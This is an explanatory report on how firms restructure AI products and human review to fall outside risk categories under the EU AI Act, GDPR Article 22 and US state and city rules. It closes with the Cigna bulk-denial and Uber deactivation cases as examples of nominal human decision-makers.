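# How firms restructure roles, workflows and companies to fall outside AI risk categories

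## What are AI risk categories, and what does a firm gain by staying outside them?

Many laws on artificial intelligence sort systems by risk and attach different duties to each category. The most prominent is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Below it are high-risk systems, then systems with only transparency duties, and finally the large remainder, which the Act leaves almost unregulated. Most of the compliance work falls on the high-risk level, so a firm whose product lies just inside that level can gain a lot by moving it just outside.

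The pyramid is a poor guide to classification. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, points out that the transparency duties run alongside the other levels rather than forming their own. The pyramid also omits a group that matters to firms trying to leave the high-risk category: systems used in a sensitive area that pose no significant risk, which Gil Gasiola calls "non-high risk". Their providers must still document why the system is not high-risk, show that assessment to authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shortened the database entry and kept the other duties. A firm that leaves the high-risk category this way therefore still has compliance work, though presumably much less than if it stayed.

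### Two routes into the high-risk category

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

The product route, Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, provided that the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and the Commission must add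 equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Makers of AI-driven machines therefore left most of the Act without changing their products, although they should face much the same duties under the machinery rules.

Article 6(2) and Annex III set out the listed-use route. The annex names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit and insurance), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, and only those uses are covered. The Commission can change the list only through a formal delegated act. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only limited tasks and do not materially influence a decision.

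A system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. The provider therefore classifies its own system, using documents it wrote. National market surveillance authorities supervise the result.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this freedom. Under the draft, if a provider presents a tool as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses across all its materials, the tool's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar for providers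 of general-purpose AI.

The guidelines date from 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, intended to adopt a final text by the end of 2026. No final text seems to have appeared by early December.

### An employer, a vendor and their duties

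An employer with 10,000 applicants might use a vendor's model to score every application and have recruiters interview the 200 people with the highest scores. No one at the employer would have to open the other 9,800 files.

Using AI to screen job applications is fairly clearly a high-risk use. The Commission's overview page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the draft guidelines treat analysing and filtering applications as a single high-risk use where the analysis may restrict access to jobs. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

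The vendor is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops or commissions an AI system and then markets it or brings it into use under their own name or brand. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Providers have most of the obligations. The vendor must run a risk management process, meet quality criteria for its training data, draw up technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, reach adequate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, maintain a quality management system and monitor the product after sale. It must also carry out a conformity assessment. Vendors of recruitment software do this themselves, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that outside bodies currently assess. The employer's obligations are mostly to use the system as instructed and put competent people in charge of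 it.

Under Article 25, an employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the scorer, substantially modifies it, or puts a tool that was not high-risk to a high-risk use.

None of the main duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because technical standards were late. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has been published, on quality management.

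Under the amended calendar, a vendor can stay outside the high-risk category's duties through timing alone. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date may keep selling further units without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that launches its scorer in November 2027 and then freezes the design therefore has no obligations under the high-risk chapter. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. Systems sold to private employers have no end date, though few machine-learning products will probably go unchanged for long.

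### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, from evasion, which means breaking a rule that does apply. The vendor avoids the high-risk duties if it stops scoring applicants and sells software that only books interview rooms. It evades them if it keeps selling the scorer and ignores duties it knows apply.

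Much conduct falls on the line between avoidance and evasion, and some scholars call it avoision. The firm follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. For example, the vendor might leave the scorer unchanged, rename the score an "insight", and have a recruiter click "approve" under the list of 200.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) searches systematically for strategies firms could use to avoid obligations under the AI Act. It includes a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. It sorts the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to a firm that succeeds.

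A firm can try to escape the Act altogether by staying outside its scope. The Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, so a firm might add a human "veneer" to a model and argue that the whole is no longer an AI system. It might make the same argument after adding a layer of conventional rule-based software, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". Or it might move the model outside the EU, where the vendor's staff would read the scores and send the employer a shortlist they had drawn up themselves. The veneer argument looks weak for a scoring tool, because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce predictions and recommendations. The offshore version is harder to dismiss because, although a recital extends the Act to output intended for use in the Union, Yew and colleagues observe that the firm can reply that a person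 produced the output.

In the exemptions tier, a firm presents its work as scientific research or as open source. Neither would help the vendor in the example much, because the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems and the research exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is research, which excludes one used for live hiring. Less obviously, a firm could build data sets or models under the research exemption and later let them end up in commercial products.

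The risk tier matters most to the employer and the vendor. A firm at this stage accepts that the Act applies and tries to qualify for a category with fewer duties. The vendor could market its scorer as a general-purpose assistant that can read CVs among many other tasks. It could also define the intended purpose so narrowly that a customer who goes slightly beyond it becomes the provider. A customer could steer a model with written prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it has made no substantial modification. Similarly, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations brings extra duties for its developer, and a firm can distil a smaller model from a larger one to stay below that threshold.

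Yew and colleagues concede that there is so far "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, and they rely on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave seeds with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". Such cases make the hypotheses plausible but don't show how common these strategies are. No court had yet interpreted the Act when the paper appeared, so some of the listed strategies may fail when first challenged. The high-risk duties are more than a year away, so direct evidence will stay scarce for a while.

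### When restructuring pays

A firm that looks only at money can put its choice as an inequality. Restructuring pays when

S > R + p × (F + T)

where S is the compliance cost saved, R the cost of restructuring, p the probability that an authority detects the arrangement and rejects it, F the fine, and T the cost of retrofitting the system to comply after all.

Published figures for S differ widely. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, a trade news article (Mills, 2026), attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems to the European Commission. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, about ten times the top of the Commission's range, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. Some of the gap may arise because the Commission's figure is an incremental cost for a typical case, while the €400,000 is a maximum.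 Any estimate made while most of the standards are missing also seems open to doubt. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules. That suggests firms do not regard the cost as trivial, but it does not help much in choosing between the estimates.

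A firm that breaches the Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99(4). For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that class. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore be fined at most €3 million. Yew and colleagues quote the Act's best-known ceiling, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but that applies to banned practices under Article 99(3).

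Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even probability of detection, p = (S − R) / (F + T). Restructuring is cheaper than compliance only when the probability of detection is below this value. For illustration, the table assumes that the vendor spends €10,000 on new documents and contracts, and that a late retrofit costs as much as timely compliance would have.

| Fine if detected | Break-even p if compliance costs €40,400 | Break-even p if compliance costs €400,000 |
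|---|---|---|
| None, retrofit only | 75% | 98% |
| €100,000 | 22% | 78% |
| €3 million | 1.0% | 11% |
| €15 million | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The size of the fine matters more than the choice of cost estimate. If authorities only order the firm to comply, restructuring is worth trying even where detection is likely, because the firm loses little more than its €10,000. If they fined at the ceiling, a detection rate of a few per cent would deter nearly everyone. But ceilings are a poor guide to actual fines, and there is no record from which to estimate F or p because nobody can yet breach the main high-risk duties. Confident claims that the Act makes avoidance rational or irrational are therefore mostly guesses about enforcement for now.

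The inequality leaves out several things. A vendor with ten similar products may pay R once and save S ten times. A product outside the category may also be quicker to launch and easier to sell to cautious customers, which adds to the gain. But a public finding of misclassification could cost the vendor more in lost contracts than in fines. Wrong classification may also lead a firm to comply with stricter rules than it needs to, as Gil Gasiola notes, and a careful firm may restructure simply to be certain which side of the line it is on.

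### Real and nominal redesign

Firms have a respectable case for redesign. A law that bases duties on risk gives firms a reason to reduce the risk, and those that do so are acting as the law intended. The European Commission describes the closed list of uses in Annex III as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most systems in the listed areas. Similarly, according to an article for business readers on the legal news site Mondaq, AI in human resources is not automatically high-risk. If the vendor actually replaces its scorer with a tool that books interviews, applicants no longer face automated ranking, and the full set of high-risk duties would protect hardly anyone. If the law also covered the booking tool, the vendor would have less reason to give up scoring.

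Critics answer that the label often changes while the risk stays the same. Yew and colleagues argue that a "human veneer", a person placed after the model, may change very little because people tend to over-rely on AI advice and pass on its errors and biases. They note in a footnote that the Act's human oversight requirements might reduce this over-reliance, but a firm that escapes the Act by adding a human reviewer no longer has to meet them.

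Both sides can be right, because they have different redesigns in mind. The redesigns differ in whether they reduce the AI output's influence on the affected person. One can measure this influence, at least in principle, by changing only an application's AI score and seeing how much the applicant's chance of an interview changes.

In the original set-up, moving an applicant from rank 5,000 to rank 100 raises their chance of an interview from zero to certainty. If a recruiter now approves the list of 200 in bulk, those chances stay the same, and the redesign is nominal. If recruiters instead read the 1,000 top-scored files without seeing the scores and pick 200, the same change in rank raises the chance from zero to about one in five on average. The score then has much less influence on that applicant's chance, but it alone still excludes the other 9,000 applicants. If recruiters read all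 10,000 files and the software only books the interviews, there is no score to influence the outcome.

The test is limited because it measures influence rather than harm. A well-validated score might treat applicants more fairly than tired recruiters do, so reducing the machine's influence could make decisions worse. The test also differs from the legal one, although the Act's exemption for listed systems uses a similar idea, material influence. Finally, it requires data on individual decisions that outsiders rarely have.

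That last limit adds costs. Reading 10,000 applications at three minutes each takes 500 hours of recruiters' time in every hiring round, and the cost of that time belongs in R along with the lawyers' fees. The bulk approval costs almost nothing. A genuine redesign should be safer from reclassification, but only if the authority can tell it from a nominal one. If it can't, p is the same for both, and the nominal redesign is the cheaper way to leave the category.

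## When does human involvement change a system's legal category?

Whether a recruiter's involvement takes an employer outside a law depends on the law's wording. Some laws cover only decisions that a machine makes alone, so they stop applying once a person really decides. Others cover any system whose output carries some weight, so a recruiter's approval changes much less. The EU's AI Act classifies a system by what the provider built it to do, which a recruiter can't change. The five laws below are roughly in order of how much difference a human decision-maker makes, starting with the most.

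### "Solely" automated: GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the firm relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

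Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Data protection authorities disregard token human involvement, rejecting a literal reading under which one click by a recruiter would take a rejection outside the article, however heavily the recruiter relied on the score. But even on their view, the article does not apply when a recruiter properly considers a file and then follows the score, because the recruiter has taken the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it.

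In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful, rather than as a right. The article would still cover only solely automated decisions. The larger change is that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. An employer with 10,000 applicants could then argue more easily that it needs automated shortlisting. Firms would also have less to gain from using nominal reviewers to avoid the article. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, and the present Article 22 applies until Parliament and Council both adopt the proposal and it takes effect.

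### "Replace or substantially replace": California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, made under the state's consumer privacy law, apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement under the rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

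An employer can therefore fall outside the California rules by training its recruiters, giving them the files and letting them overrule the score. The score can remain just as influential, because the three conditions can still hold when trained recruiters examine every file and agree with the score 99% of the time. But the definition is more specific than "solely", because it states what the person must know and do.

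The draft that California's privacy agency put into formal rulemaking in November 2024 also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example where the output is a key factor in it. The agency dropped those words in 2025. The draft would have covered an employer whose recruiters read every file but give the score a lot of weight, but the final rules probably don't.

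Some employers fall outside the rules whether or not they use human reviewers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million, hold personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data.

### "Substantially assist or replace": New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, "assist" seems to include a score that recruiters consult alongside a CV.

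The city's implementing rule is narrower. It applies only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants with a formula that gives 40% to the vendor's score, 30% to experience and 30% to a written test. The law covers the employer because the score has the largest weight. If the employer lowers the score to 33% and raises experience to 34% and the written test to 33%, it has a good argument that it is outside the law, although the score matters nearly as much as before. As the rule is written, the employer need not involve a recruiter at all, though the city could argue that the combined ranking is itself an output on which the employer relies. Changing the weights can therefore help an employer avoid the law at least as much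 as changing who decides.

### "Materially influence": Colorado

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 that covered high-risk systems acting as a "substantial factor" in important decisions, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

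The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no high-risk category. Its duties apply when automated decision-making technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or insurance. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a negligible one) in the decision and must affect the outcome. The statute lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can do this. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

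Commentators rate this threshold as higher or lower depending on what they compare it with. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes "materially influence" as a higher bar than the old "substantial factor" test. Despite its name, that test was easy to meet under the 2024 definition, because a system only had to assist a decision whose outcome it was capable of changing. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications firms, calls the new threshold significantly lower than California's. Both comparisons seem right.

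The threshold moved again in rulemaking, when the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two readings of "de minimis". Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not become de minimis because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role. If a score contributes a quarter of an assessment and other evidence the rest, the law covers the score under Standard 1 but quite possibly not under Standard 2.

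The department's interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The legislature removed "substantial" from the statute in May, and the department has thus been preparing to put it back through the definition of "de minimis". It seems uncertain whether a court would accept a reading so far from the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, when the law's main duties begin.

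Under both of Colorado's standards, the Department of Law would presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision is consistent with it, and the decision-maker either reviewed the output or saw information that it had screened. The firm can rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, evidence for a rebuttal includes a recruiter having recorded a judgement before seeing the score, never seen it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, the test is whether someone with authority and subject knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. A recruiter who sees the score first can meet that description, although the score may well influence how they read the file.

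Crenshaw objects that the consistency condition confuses correlation with causation, because it is also met when a careful reviewer independently reaches the tool's conclusion. When nearly everyone is rejected, for instance, agreement with the tool is almost no evidence that it influenced the decisions. If recruiters choose 200 of 10,000 applicants without regard to the score, 98% of the people they reject will also be outside the score's top 200.

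That objection is weaker against a presumption than it would be against a final test. Unlike the applicant, the employer can see and record how the recruiter worked. Crenshaw acknowledges that the October draft accepts independent review, consistently applied cut-offs and other contemporaneous evidence as rebuttal. He would still strike the consistency condition and base the test on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review, which would make Colorado's rule much like California's.

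The Colorado General Assembly separately excluded conversational tools that answer questions or generate content. The exclusion applies only if nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends the tool for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A vendor of a general assistant can meet much of this with sales material and a policy document, but it could not do the same for a tool sold to score CVs.

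### Intended purpose: the EU AI Act

Human involvement does the least to change a system's legal category under the AI Act. In paragraph 70 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. A person's involvement cannot change that purpose, so "it has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human oversight, which a provider might cite as grounds for exemption, is one of the duties the Act imposes once a system is high-risk.

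The timing of the test supports the same conclusion. The provider must classify the system before it goes on the market or into service, when there may be no reviewer whose diligence anyone could examine. A system can be high-risk even if no one is using it. Under the other four laws, coverage depends mostly on what an employer does with the output, so the same software can be covered at one employer and not at another.

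Paragraph 71 leaves human involvement a smaller role, as evidence. A system with a listed purpose can still leave the high-risk category through the Article 6(3) filter if it meets one of four conditions, and the way people work with it can help show that it does:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity without materially changing that result.
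- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task before the assessment begins.

Only the pattern-detection condition mentions human review. The European Commission interprets "proper" human review as meaningful and comprehensive, and requires the reviewer to consider both the system's result and what the original assessor considered. Even with such review, the system may only compare finished assessments with earlier ones and may not propose a new assessment.

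For preparatory tasks, the guidelines distinguish general information from an evaluation of the case. Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome for a particular claimant is not, regardless of who signs the decision. In recruitment, Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission's examples of exempt systems include CV parsers and interview schedulers. A tool that writes a job description can also be exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and qualifications, but not if the tool works out the qualifications from a high-level description. Human work does change the category here, because the recruiter has done the part that calls for judgement.

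A vendor cannot use the filter for a system that scores job applicants. A system that performs profiling always stays high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform at work. Under the draft guidelines, scoring and ranking also do not count as narrow procedural tasks. Requiring three recruiters to review every score would not change the classification.

A vendor might contest this reading because the opening words of Article 6(3) refer to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of decision-making, and a recruiter who truly decides arguably removes that influence. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the four conditions are exhaustive, that providers must interpret them narrowly, and that there is no separate assessment of risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities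 to follow them. The vendor's argument would not help a profiling system anyway, since the Act's text excludes such systems from the filter.

### What counts as meaningful review

Where a rule depends on human involvement, regulators have had to decide how much the person must do. The main European text is still the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities. The guidelines, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed, require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The firm should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

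The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises firms that reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it, rather than apply it routinely.

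Colorado's statute has one of the most specific definitions of human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. Colorado uses this definition for a remedy that rejected applicants can request, as far as it is commercially reasonable. An employer that provides the review is still subject to the law.

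The AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have competence, training, authority and support. They must also be able to understand, disregard or override its output.

These texts largely agree on authority, competence and information, but they address time less directly. The Dutch data protection authority warned about time pressure in guidance published for consultation in 2025, but none of the tests compared here sets a minimum time per case. The duty to consider the relevant data implies a lower limit. A recruiter who confirms 9,800 rejections in an eight-hour day has about three seconds for each, which is not long enough to open most files. At three minutes a file, it is harder to tell whether the recruiter considered the data, and a regulator would probably need logs of what the recruiter opened and how often they departed from the score.

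Authority is also easier to document than to verify. A firm can write "may override" into a job description, but recruiters may have little authority in practice if they must justify each override to a manager and can accept a score without comment. The definitions only partly address this, through phrases such as Colorado's "does not default".

### The dispute over minor aids

Industry groups want narrow tests mainly because they fear that broad ones would cover ordinary office work. CCIA warns that ambiguities in Colorado's law could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations and leave firms with a different rule in every state. It asks for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. Crenshaw wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people,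 such as an eligibility threshold, because those tools exercise no discretion.

Almost every hiring decision passes through some software, so a law that covered every spreadsheet would produce many notices and little protection. Legislators can avoid this by listing exceptions. The Colorado General Assembly excluded calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning, as well as tools that solely summarise or organise information for human review. Local Law 144 has a similar list. With such a list, spreadsheets are not much of a reason to weaken the test for scoring systems.

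Vendors have sought a still narrower test. California's Assembly Bill 331, a 2023 proposal that did not pass, covered only tools developed to make a consequential decision or to be a "controlling factor" in one. Workday, a large seller of human resources software, reportedly promoted this wording in several states. A firm could fall outside this test by showing that some other factor could have changed the result, which is easy whenever a recruiter has the formal power to overrule the tool.

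Consumer groups think even the current Colorado draft leaves deployers too much room. EPIC, a privacy advocacy organisation, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. This concern applies particularly to Standard 2, because a firm decides how much other information to show its recruiters and afterwards describes how much that information mattered. A narrower test makes the result depend more on the firm's own account of its decisions.

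CCIA's proposal seems too broad because "full decision authority" describes a reviewer's powers without showing whether the reviewer used them. The case for excluding fixed cut-offs is better, at least where people chose the criterion and can explain it, because an applicant can understand and challenge a minimum grade. That case is much weaker if the cut-off applies to a number that a machine-learning model produced.

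### The employer under all five tests

The table applies the tests to the employer with 10,000 applicants and 200 interview places. It assumes that every law covers the employer and the jobs. Courts have not ruled on most of these points, so the entries are only likely results.

| Test | Recruiters approve the top 200 in bulk | Recruiters read the top 1,000 files without scores | Recruiters read all 10,000 files with scores | Software only books interviews |
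|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Covered for the 9,000 unread | Outside if the review is real | Outside |
| California | Covered | Covered for the 9,000 unread | Outside if reviewers meet the three conditions | Outside |
| New York City | Covered | Covered | Depends on the score's weight | Outside |
| Colorado, October draft | Covered | Covered for the 9,000 unread | Presumed covered if the outcome matches the score; rebuttable | Outside |
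| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt through the Article 6(3) filter |

The legal tests differ most when recruiters read every candidate's file with the score beside it. The decision counts as human under data protection law and California's rules. In New York, the answer depends on how much weight the score is given, and in Colorado it depends on evidence of the score's influence. Under the AI Act, the recruiters' involvement does not change the system's category.

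The legal tests differ much less on screening. If 10,000 people apply and recruiters read only the 1,000 top-scoring files, the employer can truthfully report that a person chose every interviewee. But the score alone excluded the other 9,000 applicants, so even a "controlling factor" test should cover those rejections. An employer that describes only how it chose from the shortlist can make its process look much more human than it was for most applicants, so an authority would need to ask specifically about the rejected files.

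The recruiters who read the 1,000 files never see the score, so they cannot meet California's definition of human involvement, which requires the reviewer to analyse the output. The employer could answer, probably correctly, that it does not use the output to make decisions at this stage. But a cautious employer might show recruiters the score just to fit the definition, which would give the system more influence.

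Cost may also discourage employers from real review, which would take recruiters 500 hours in this example. An employer that remains covered by Colorado's law must give notice, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days and offer human review to rejected applicants who ask. If 2% of the 9,800 rejected applicants asked, recruiters would have 196 files to read, which would take about ten hours at three minutes a file or about fifty hours at fifteen minutes. Notices and explanations would add to this work, but software can produce most of them. For this employer, complying with the law looks cheaper than using real review to fall outside it.

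## What do nominal human decision-makers do in practice?

A nominal reviewer formally takes or approves a decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply yet, but other rules have long depended on whether a person made the decision. Records from health insurance, ride-hailing, medicine and driving show some of what these people did and occasionally why firms relied on them.

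### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to investigate how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. A program called PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted a given test. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A doctor who had worked there told the reporters that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

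Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed.

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. Signing denials in bulk made small claims worth rejecting. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Nominal review therefore changed outcomes as well as speeding up decisions, since Cigna would probably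 have paid many of these claims if a doctor had had to read each file.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain further.

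The evidence of Cigna's intent is unusually direct, though it doesn't show a plan to escape a rule. A former official who helped conceive the program said "we thought it might fall into a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The documented aim was to save money. Cigna went ahead knowing that the doctor's signature might not satisfy the law, which fits the idea of avoision quite well.

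A congressional committee then asked Cigna for documents. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older people) appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These refusals were not PXDX denials, and people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure is only weak evidence of PXDX's error rate.

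Patients also sued over plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their class action proceed. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed professionals who consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona went further against bulk signing with House Bill 2175. Since July 2026 it has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, but neither law sets a minimum time for the review.

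### Uber's driver deactivations

The outcome of Uber's dispute with four drivers depended on what a company must prove about its human reviewers. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software detected possible fraud, and according to Uber a specialised team then investigated each case under internal protocols and closed an account only if two employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that in 2021 the court found "meaningful human intervention" on the basis of Uber's explanation, so the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions did not apply.

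The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments against Uber and Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber said that its risk team in Krakow had investigated manually, but it did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases where staff contacted a driver after a temporary block and based their decision on that conversation.

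The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview gives the reviewer information the software did not have and leaves a record, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer was open to persuasion.

Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the result as a rejection of Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". That is fair for three drivers, but the court held that Uber had not shown what the two people in its procedure did, not that the procedure could never count.

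In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the decisions to two drivers, and penalties had reached €584,000. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied further information only about the human review, and nothing meaningful about the profiling that came before it.

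A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing them properly. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

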